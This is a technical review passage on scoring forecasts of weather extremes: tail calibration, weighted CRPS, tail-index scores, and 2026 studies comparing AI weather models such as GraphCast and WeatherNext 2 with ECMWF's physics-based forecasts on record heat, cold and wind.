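Ordinary calibration does not guarantee tail calibration. Suppose outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the forecaster predicts an even spread from −1 to 1 on half the days and from 0 to 2 on the others. The values of $F(y)$ are then spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the forecaster passes the standard check. But the forecasts give outcomes above 0.9 an average probability of 30%, when only 10% of outcomes are that high.

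Tail calibration also detects the exponential forecaster from the start of this section, whose forecast is wrong because the outcomes follow the mixture. The forecaster predicts one outcome above 10 in 22,000 independent cases, but about seven occur. If the forecast were right, seven or more would occur in fewer than one in 10,000 such test sets. The expected difference in CRPS would be only about half its standard error.

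### Rain forecasts for central Europe

Allen and colleagues applied these checks to 81,548 one-day-ahead forecasts of rain and snow at 112 stations in 2017 and 2018. They started from ECMWF's 51-member ensemble, which gives zero probability to any amount above its highest member. They then used two correction methods to turn the ensemble into a complete distribution. One method used a logistic distribution and the other a generalized extreme value distribution, which has a more flexible tail. They fitted both by minimizing the CRPS.

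The logistic forecasts had a CRPS about 1% better than the extreme value forecasts. Both looked reliable in the ordinary calibration check, but the logistic forecasts had tails that were far too light. At thresholds of 10 and 15 mm, tests rejected both the frequency and the sizes of exceedances they predicted. An evaluator who used only the CRPS and ordinary calibration would have chosen the method with unreliable probabilities of heavy rain.

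Allen and colleagues judge the extreme value forecasts to be tail calibrated, though their test results are mixed. The table gives the p-values; a low value is evidence against the forecast.

| Threshold | Approximate share of cases above it | Frequency of exceedances | Sizes of exceedances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 3% | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 10 mm | 1% | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 15 mm | 0.5% | 0.04 | 0.83 |

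The tests assume independent cases, but one storm can bring heavy rain to many stations on the same day. So the p-values are probably too low, and the evidence against the extreme value forecasts is weaker than it looks. The same problem affects the logistic forecasts, but their p-values were zero to numerical precision.

### How much data the checks need

With $k$ independent exceedances, the occurrence ratio has a relative standard error of about $1/\sqrt{k}$. Estimating it to within 10% with 95% confidence takes nearly 400 exceedances, roughly the number above 15 mm in the rain data. For a one-in-1,000 event, that requires almost 400,000 cases, or about 1,000 years of daily forecasts at one place. Evaluators therefore have to pool many places or lower the threshold. Pooled cases provide less information when one event affects them all, and evaluators may learn little about the real extremes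 from a lower threshold.

Pooling cases can also hide errors that cancel out. Allen and colleagues describe a forecaster who overstates the probability of every extreme by 50% on half the days and understates it by 50% on the others. The forecast probabilities and sizes are right on average, so the forecasts pass. Splitting the cases by information available beforehand, such as the season or the forecast itself, would reveal the problem, but each group needs a few hundred extremes of its own.

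A forecast can also pass the test without being useful. The climatological forecaster in the earlier simulation passes even though it uses no information about the day. Allen and colleagues suggest preferring the forecast that stays calibrated when the evaluator splits the cases by more information, but this rule does not rank forecasts that fail the test.

### The whole distribution of CRPS values

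Taillardat and colleagues propose looking at all the CRPS values on extreme days instead of their average. When the outcome $y$ is far above the forecast, the CRPS is close to $y$ minus a constant that depends on the forecast. For an exponential forecast with mean $m$, the constant is $1.5m$.

When an outcome is very high, its CRPS is roughly the outcome minus a number that depends on the forecast. A climatological forecast is the same every day, so this number is constant, and high up in the tail the CRPS values have nearly the same distribution as the outcomes. If a forecaster anticipates high outcomes, the number is larger on those days, which changes the distribution. One method fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the outcomes above a threshold and measures how far the CRPS values on the same days depart from it. It converts this distance into an index that is 0 for the climatological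 forecaster and at most 1.

In their simulation, the extremist had the highest index, ahead of the ideal forecaster. This is the forecaster's dilemma again, because the index uses only days with extreme outcomes. The extremist's forecast mean is 1.5 times too high, which makes the constant 1.5 times too large as well, so exaggeration raises the index as real knowledge would. Because the index alone doesn't show whether a forecast is good, Taillardat and colleagues restrict it to forecasts that are already calibrated. On six-hour rainfall forecasts for France, methods with a tail taken from extreme value theory scored better on the index, and an earlier study of the same forecasts had also favoured them.

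### Scores for the tail index

Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, avoid the limits on proper scores by scoring ratios of the largest outcomes. They divide each of the $k$ largest of $n$ outcomes by the outcome ranked $k+1$. If the outcomes have a heavy tail with index $\gamma$, the ratios approximately follow a Pareto distribution, in which the probability of exceeding $x$ is $x^{-1/\gamma}$. The evaluator works out the tail index that each competing model implies and scores the corresponding Pareto distribution on the ratios.

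For the log score, the average loss is

$$\log\gamma + \Big(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\Big)\hat\gamma,$$

where $\hat\gamma$ is the average logarithm of the ratios. This is lowest at $\gamma=\hat\gamma$, which is the Hill estimator, a standard estimate of the tail index.

A twCRPS with a fixed threshold evaluates the same part of the distribution however much data arrives. Here the threshold rises with the sample size if $k$ grows more slowly than $n$, so the score depends more and more on the tail index alone. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger proved that the average score then converges to its expected value under the true tail. The score is proper for the distribution of the ratios, but not for the complete forecast.

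The score still needs a lot of data to identify the correct index. If the true index is 1, the expected loss is 2.000 for the correct model and 2.016 for one with an index of 1.2. It takes about 450 ratios for this difference to reach two standard errors. In simulations with 1,000 outcomes, the score did not reliably identify the correct index from 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.5. With 100,000 outcomes from a Fréchet distribution, it identified the correct index in all 100 samples, for every $k$ tested. For the Burr, another heavy-tailed distribution, it did so consistently only when $k$ was a small share of the sample.

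Choosing $k$ involves the same compromise as choosing a threshold. A small $k$ gives noisy scores, and a large one includes outcomes that don't belong to the tail. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger recommend reporting the ranking over a range of $k$ where it is stable.

The method works only for heavy tails, and the theory assumes independent outcomes from a single distribution. The method is therefore better suited to choosing a model for insurance claims than to comparing daily forecasts that change with conditions. Dividing by a high outcome also removes the scale, so two models with the same tail index get the same score even if one predicts extremes ten times as often, a difference the occurrence ratio would show.

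Bladt and Øhlenschlæger used the scores to rank five Pareto models of injury claims from car accidents in the United States. The ranking stayed the same when they split the claims by one characteristic of the policyholders, but changed when they split them by another. The groups probably have different tails, which a single index for all claims would hide.

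## What happened when weather models were tested on record-breaking extremes?

AI weather models looked worse than the leading physics-based model when researchers scored single-valued forecasts on the records that occurred. But when researchers scored full predictive distributions over all cases, AI ensembles forecast record heat and cold better than the physics-based ensemble. Results for wind are mixed, and some rankings depend on which dataset researchers treat as the true weather.

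### Single-valued forecasts on observed records

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three neural networks, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. All four give a single value for each place and time.

The records came from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines old observations with a single version of its model. A value in 2020 counted as a record if it was more extreme than any value from 1979 to 2017 in the same calendar month and grid cell, about 25 km wide. Most of the AI models had trained on that period. In 2020, land outside Antarctica had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is for one cell at one time, so a single heatwave can produce thousands.

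Over all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had a lower RMSE than HRES for temperature at most lead times, and all three AI models did for wind. On record-breaking events alone, HRES had the lowest RMSE for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage in the first few days. The AI models forecast fewer records than occurred. They also forecast the record events as less extreme than they were, and this error grew almost linearly with the margin by which the event broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues inferred that the models have an "implicit cap" near the most extreme values in their training data.

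The study took precautions against the forecaster's dilemma, in which scoring only observed extremes rewards exaggerated forecasts. It reported errors over all cases and counted false alarms as well as missed records. It also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast adapted to ECMWF's operational data, using only cases where both models had forecast a record. HRES still did better on the records.

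A press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) quoted one of the researchers as saying that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable". In conference slides three days later, Zhang and colleagues limited the finding to single-valued AI models and said they were still evaluating probabilistic ones. In their paper, they had predicted that probabilistic models would probably have similar difficulties because they learn from the same historical data.

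### A mean compared with a simulated outcome

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that the comparison mixed two types of forecast. The AI models were trained to minimise squared error, so each value they forecast estimates the mean of the possible outcomes. HRES simulates one possible outcome, which may be more or less extreme than the mean.

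Suppose tomorrow's temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 38 °C and a spread of 2 °C, and the record is 40 °C. The table compares the mean with a single random draw from this distribution over many such days.

| Forecast | Share of days with a record forecast | Average error on record days | RMSE on record days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean, 38 °C | 0% | −3.05 °C | 3.18 °C |
| One random draw | 16% | −3.05 °C | 3.76 °C |

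Records occur on 16% of these days, but the mean never exceeds 40 °C, so a perfect forecast of the mean would never predict a record. This can explain why the AI models forecast too few records.

It can also explain why their errors grew with the margin, as the shortfall did in the simulation of the forecaster's dilemma. On days above 42 °C in that simulation, the average error of the mean forecast is −4.75 °C, although nothing caps the forecast. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues prove in *Beyond the record* (2026) that the shortfall of any ideal mean forecast never shrinks as the threshold rises, if the information behind the forecast stays the same.

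But the objection does not explain why HRES had a lower RMSE than the AI models. In the table, a random draw underpredicts the records by as much as the mean does, and its RMSE is higher. If HRES were only another draw from the distribution whose mean the AI models estimate, it would have had a higher RMSE than an ideal mean, even on records. So either HRES had information that the AI models lacked, or the AI forecasts were worse than an ideal mean, or the choice of data favoured HRES.

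Wessel and colleagues report another sign of this. On heat records in 2022, HRES was above the mean of ECMWF's ensemble in more than 80% of cases. They attribute this to a single run not shrinking towards the mean, but an ordinary ensemble member is also a single run and would be above the mean only about half the time. HRES's finer grid may have contributed, and so may the dataset that defined the true temperatures, which came from the same model as HRES.

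### The potential CRPS

One way to compare single-valued forecasts fairly is to turn each model's values into predictive distributions by the same method, then score the distributions. Biegert and colleagues did this in June 2026 with isotonic distributional regression. For each place, variable and lead time, the method finds the distributions with the lowest average CRPS on the test outcomes, provided only that a higher forecast never reduces the probability of exceeding any threshold. That lowest average is the *potential CRPS*. A weighted version uses the threshold-weighted CRPS (twCRPS) instead.

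The potential CRPS measures the information in a forecast and ignores systematic errors in its values. Suppose a model forecasts 34, 36 and 38 °C for three days, and the outcomes are 36, 39 and 42 °C. Its RMSE is 3.1 °C, but its potential CRPS is zero because the forecasts rank the days correctly. A meteorologist who knew how the model's forecasts relate to outcomes could have used them to anticipate the hottest day.

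Biegert and colleagues scored 2020 forecasts from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and HRES, using ERA5 as the truth for all of them. GraphCast scored better than HRES for temperature, wind, air pressure and rainfall at every lead time when the threshold was the monthly record. The models' ranking changed little as the threshold rose from ordinary values to records.

The example with three days also shows the method's main weakness. It fits the distributions to the same outcomes that it then scores, so the result is an upper limit on performance. If the method is fitted to earlier years instead, its distributions contain only values that have already occurred and give no probability to a new record. The weighted score then equals the margin by which the outcome breaks the record, regardless of the model. The potential CRPS is therefore evidence that the AI models' values contain useful information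 about records, but the method could not forecast records in practice.

In parallel work with Zhang, Biegert and colleagues tested forecasts for 2022, starting all models from the same data and scoring them against the same data. HRES again did best when they scored only the observed records. On the weighted potential CRPS, it did best at short lead times but not consistently at longer ones. The AI models' errors came mainly from missed records, while those of HRES came mainly from false alarms. HRES therefore seems to have had more information about records in the first few days, while much of its remaining advantage came from the AI models understating extremes.

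### Ensembles for record heat

Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles rather than single-valued forecasts. They tested two AI ensembles from Google: WeatherNext 2, which was trained on the CRPS, and WeatherGen, an operational version of GenCast. The reference was ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble. They also included a statistically corrected version of it, because weather services usually correct raw forecasts before issuing them.

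The test covered forecasts of temperature two metres above land in 2022, made up to five days ahead. The thresholds were quantiles and records from ERA5 for 1979 to 2017, calculated separately for each grid cell, month and time of day. Forecasts were compared with the analysis that HRES starts from, which is ECMWF's estimate of the weather at that moment. Because the thresholds were fixed in advance and every case was included, the scores did not reward exaggerated forecasts.

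The table shows results for heat records. The first two columns are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last gives the range over all lead times. An occurrence ratio above 1 means that more records occurred than the ensemble predicted.

| Ensemble | twCRPS gain over ECMWF's raw ensemble | Occurrence ratio | Records above every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 22–24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |
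| WeatherGen | 20% | 0.94–0.96 | 11–21% |
| ECMWF, corrected | 11–12% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| ECMWF, raw | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |

WeatherNext 2's gain was almost the same at every threshold from the 90th percentile up to the record. Both AI ensembles predicted the sizes of exceedances reliably. Differences in performance from the raw ensemble were statistically significant in Diebold–Mariano tests for every combination of model, score, threshold and lead time.

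The last column covers only observed records, so it would mislead an evaluator who used it alone. The corrected ensemble has the smallest share of records that exceeded every member, but it forecast about 39% more records than occurred. Its normal distributions were too wide at the top, which reduces misses but increases false alarms. The twCRPS penalizes both, and the AI ensembles scored clearly better on it.

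CRPS training gave unreliable tails in the British wind forecasts discussed earlier. The calibration of WeatherNext 2 suggests that a model trained on the CRPS can produce reliable tails, at least for temperature, which varies smoothly and offers many cases to learn from.

The gains varied widely by region. WeatherNext 2 improved on the raw ensemble's Brier score for records by more than 30% in Asia but by only 9% to 12% in Australia and the southern mid-latitudes, where WeatherGen improved on it by 1% to 2%.

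### Ensembles for heat, cold and wind

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested more models and variables on a coarser grid (1.5° instead of 0.25°). They compared ECMWF's ensemble with WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast. Forecasts covered land in 2022 at lead times of two to ten days. ERA5 provided both the records, from 1979 to 2021, and the outcomes in the main test.

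They also moved the threshold beyond the record. They measured the extra distance in units of the year-to-year standard deviation of the highest (or lowest) value in that month at that place. The table gives the range of twCRPS gains for the four AI ensembles.

| Extreme | 2 days ahead, at the record | 2 days ahead, two units beyond | 10 days ahead, at the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18.0–34.4% | 55.1–61.7% | 1.9–10.1% |
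| Cold | 33.7–40.6% | 20.0–41.5% | 8.9–16.8% |

The AI ensembles' advantage over ECMWF's ensemble for temperature shrinks with lead time, but all four still did better at the record level, even ten days ahead. Their advantage grows for heat records broken by a wide margin, which looks like the opposite of the cap that Zhang and colleagues inferred.

For wind two days ahead, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 improved the twCRPS at the record by 18.9%, 16.1% and 15.7% over ECMWF's ensemble. GenCast-mini was 29.1% worse than the ensemble, but it runs on a coarser grid than the full GenCast, so its result is weak evidence of how the full model would perform.

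### Better in the tail, worse on the records

Two days ahead, WeatherNext 2 had a 20.8% better twCRPS for heat records than ECMWF's ensemble. But its ordinary CRPS was 3.1% worse (1.345 °C against 1.305 °C) on the cases where a heat record occurred. Both results can be true because the two scores cover different cases and different parts of the forecast.

Heat records make up only about 0.1% of the cases. The CRPS on observed records leaves out the other 99.9%, while the twCRPS averages over all cases. When no record occurs, the twCRPS penalises only the probability that the forecast gave to a record.

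In a case with a record, the ordinary CRPS has two parts, which meet at the old record $r$:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{r} F(x)^2\,dx \;+\; \int_{r}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\big)^2\,dx.$$

The integral up to $r$ is a penalty for probability below the record, and the integral from $r$ upward is the twCRPS.

Van Velthoven and colleagues split the total twCRPS gain between cases with a record and cases without one. For WeatherNext 2, about 99% of the gain came from cases without a record, and its twCRPS on observed records hardly changed. The extra 0.04 °C in its ordinary CRPS must therefore come almost entirely from the integral below the record. On days when records were broken, WeatherNext 2 put more probability on temperatures well below the record than ECMWF's ensemble did. On all other days, it put less probability on a record than the ensemble did.

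The reversal can be even sharper when one forecaster has the correct probabilities. Suppose a record is possible on 100 days and occurs on ten of them, each time beating the old record by 2 °C. One forecaster gives a record a probability of 30% every day and another gives the correct 10%. If both forecast the size of the records correctly, a forecast probability of $p$ has a CRPS of $2(1-p)^2$ on a day with a record and $2p^2$ on a day without one.

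| Days | Total twCRPS, 30% forecast | Total twCRPS, 10% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 with a record | 9.8 | 16.2 |
| 90 without a record | 16.2 | 1.8 |
| All 100 | 26.0 | 18.0 |

The correct forecast is 31% better overall than the one that triples the stated risk, but 65% worse on the record days, so an evaluator who looked only at the ten records would choose the forecaster who overstates the risk.

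In real forecasts of heat two units beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 had a 60.9% better twCRPS than ECMWF's ensemble, but its CRPS was 17.9% worse on the cases where such heat was observed. GenCast-mini's twCRPS was 55.1% better, and its CRPS on the observed cases was 20.3% worse. The main reason is that ECMWF's ensemble forecast such extremes far too often, judged against ERA5, so it did comparatively well when they occurred and badly the rest of the time.

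WeatherNext 2's heat results are almost entirely evidence that it gives little probability to records that don't occur. That is a real skill, and users benefit from fewer false alarms, but it is different from recognising a record that is about to occur. Other models had a more even mix, with 54% to 58% of the heat gains for ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini at the record threshold coming from cases without a record. For cold two units beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 did much better than ECMWF's ensemble on the events themselves, with an average twCRPS of 0.379 °C against 0.737 °C.

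### Two opposite occurrence ratios

Van Velthoven and colleagues define the occurrence ratio as forecast records divided by observed records, while Wessel and colleagues use the inverse. A value above 1 therefore means too many forecast records in the first paper and too few in the second. The table gives both versions for heat two units beyond the record, forecast two days ahead.

| Ensemble | Forecast ÷ observed | Observed ÷ forecast |
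|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | 8.31 | 0.12 |
| GenCast-mini | 2.52 | 0.40 |
| U-Cast | 2.22 | 0.45 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 0.68 | 1.47 |
| ArchesWeatherGen | 0.64 | 1.56 |

All four AI ensembles scored better than ECMWF's, but two of them forecast more than twice as many deep heat records as occurred, and the other two forecast about a third too few. A model can therefore have a better twCRPS than a poor reference without producing reliable probabilities.

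Even with the definitions aligned, the papers' results for ECMWF's ensemble seem to conflict. Wessel and colleagues found that it forecast too few heat records, with 1.48 observed for each one forecast, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it forecast more than eight times as many deep heat records as occurred. The papers use different thresholds, and different datasets to determine whether a record occurred.

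### Which dataset counts as the truth

No dataset gives the true temperature of every grid cell. ERA5 uses an older version of ECMWF's model with cells about 31 km wide, while the HRES analysis uses a newer version with cells about 9 km wide. The two datasets differ most over mountains and coasts and in parts of the tropics. In Wessel and colleagues' test, which used the same thresholds for both, ERA5 had 622,799 heat records and the HRES analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 cases were records in both.

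Model rankings can depend on which dataset is used to measure the errors. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated a version of Zhang and colleagues' test for 2020 on a coarser grid. They kept the ERA5 records fixed and changed only this dataset. The table shows the RMSE of two-day-ahead forecasts for those records, in °C for heat and cold and in metres per second for wind.

| Extreme | Errors measured against | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
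|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Heat | HRES analysis | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| Cold | ERA5 | 2.51 | 2.00 | 2.26 | 1.91 |
| Cold | HRES analysis | 1.25 | 1.69 | 1.70 | 1.69 |
| Wind | ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind | HRES analysis | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

For heat and cold, every AI model did better than HRES when evaluated against ERA5 and worse when evaluated against the HRES analysis. The ranking also reverses when all cases are included, so the reversal has little to do with extremes. A model tends to do best against the dataset it was trained on or initialized from.

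In their main test, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis. This is the usual convention, meant to avoid penalising a model for differences between the datasets. If the heat rows follow this convention, the scores of 0.87 for HRES and 1.42 to 1.48 for the AI models are measured against different datasets, which may not be equally easy to match. Zhang and colleagues also scored HRES and AI models that start from the HRES analysis against that same analysis. HRES still had the lower error on records, so the convention cannot fully explain its advantage.

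The October results for ensembles also depend on which dataset the forecasts are checked against. When Wessel and colleagues switched from the HRES analysis to ERA5, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen lost most of their advantage, and ECMWF's ensemble had better Brier scores for records at midnight UTC. In forecasts for 2020, by contrast, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly outperformed ECMWF's ensemble against ERA5 but was the worst of all the models against the HRES analysis.

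Van Velthoven and colleagues saw the same when they switched in the other direction. Over all temperature cases two days ahead, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini had a better CRPS than ECMWF's ensemble before the switch and a 43% to 61% worse one after it. WeatherNext 2, whose final training used the HRES analysis, was 31% better than ECMWF's ensemble. For heat records, the three ERA5-trained ensembles mostly did worse than ECMWF's at the record itself, but their relative results improved as the threshold moved further beyond it, and nearly all became better than ECMWF's.

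As a check that depends less on either dataset, Wessel and colleagues compared the ensembles with readings from 5,778 weather stations, each with its own record. For forecasts of station records, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 10% better than that of ECMWF's ensemble at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours, and WeatherGen's was 7% and 16% better. At 72 hours, WeatherNext 2's gain was less than half of the 24% measured against the HRES analysis. The stations are not fully independent, because both datasets include their readings, but the station results support the direction of the result for heat.

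### Few events at the deepest thresholds

Van Velthoven and colleagues had only 28 heat cases, 203 cold cases and 200 wind cases at two units beyond the record, and four heat cases at 2.5 units. If the 28 heat cases were independent, the occurrence ratio would have a relative standard error of about 19%. The real uncertainty is larger because neighbouring cells in the same heatwave are far from independent.

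Chance alone is unlikely to explain an excess as large as ECMWF's eightfold one, but it may explain smaller differences at this depth. The small sample also limits what the heat gains of 55% to 62% can show, because they rest on millions of cases without a deep record, which measure false alarms well, and only 28 cases with one, which measure how each model forecasts the event itself. Both October studies cover a single year, and an unusual heatwave can change the results for a whole region.

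### What remains of the original finding

Some AI models can forecast temperatures beyond historical records. Several AI ensembles gave useful probabilities for record heat and cold, and WeatherNext 2 forecast about the right number of heat records.

These tests do not show whether the models can extrapolate to weather unlike anything in their training data. A new local record may resemble conditions that a global model has already seen elsewhere, and unfamiliar weather patterns can occur without breaking a record. Wessel and colleagues suggest retraining models without certain extremes and testing whether they can still forecast them.

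The original finding holds up best for wind. In the table for 2020, HRES has the lowest RMSE on wind records against both datasets. It also had the lowest RMSE five and ten days ahead, and when the HRES analysis was used to identify the records. An ordinary single run would not do better than an ideal mean on these cases, so probably either HRES had better information about strong winds or the AI models smoothed them more than an ideal mean would.

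Some long-range forecasts were heavily smoothed. Ten days ahead, FuXi forecast 38 wind records for 2020, while ERA5 had 2,676 and HRES forecast 4,681.

The advantage of HRES still depends on what the user needs. In two-day forecasts judged against ERA5, HRES caught 43% of wind records, but only 25% of the records it forecast occurred. FuXi caught 24%, and 70% of the records it forecast occurred. When Van Velthoven and colleagues compared only cases where both HRES and an AI model had forecast a wind record, each AI model had the lower error against ERA5, but results against the HRES analysis were mixed.

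AI ensembles do not yet have a consistent advantage for wind either. ArchesWeatherGen improved on ECMWF's ensemble at every depth and lead time in the main test. U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 lost their advantage for deep records at longer lead times, and ten days ahead WeatherNext 2 forecast about five times as many deep wind records as occurred. Two days ahead, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast had a better twCRPS than ECMWF's ensemble for wind records, but their CRPS on the observed records was 31% and 27% worse, respectively. The heat forecasts showed the same reversal.

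In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) made ensembles from three single-valued AI models, including GraphCast and FuXi, by running each 50 times from slightly altered starting conditions. This narrowed the gap to ECMWF's ensemble and to an AI ensemble trained on a probabilistic score, but did not close it. The choice of model mattered more than how the starting conditions were altered, and the models captured extreme temperatures better than extreme rainfall.
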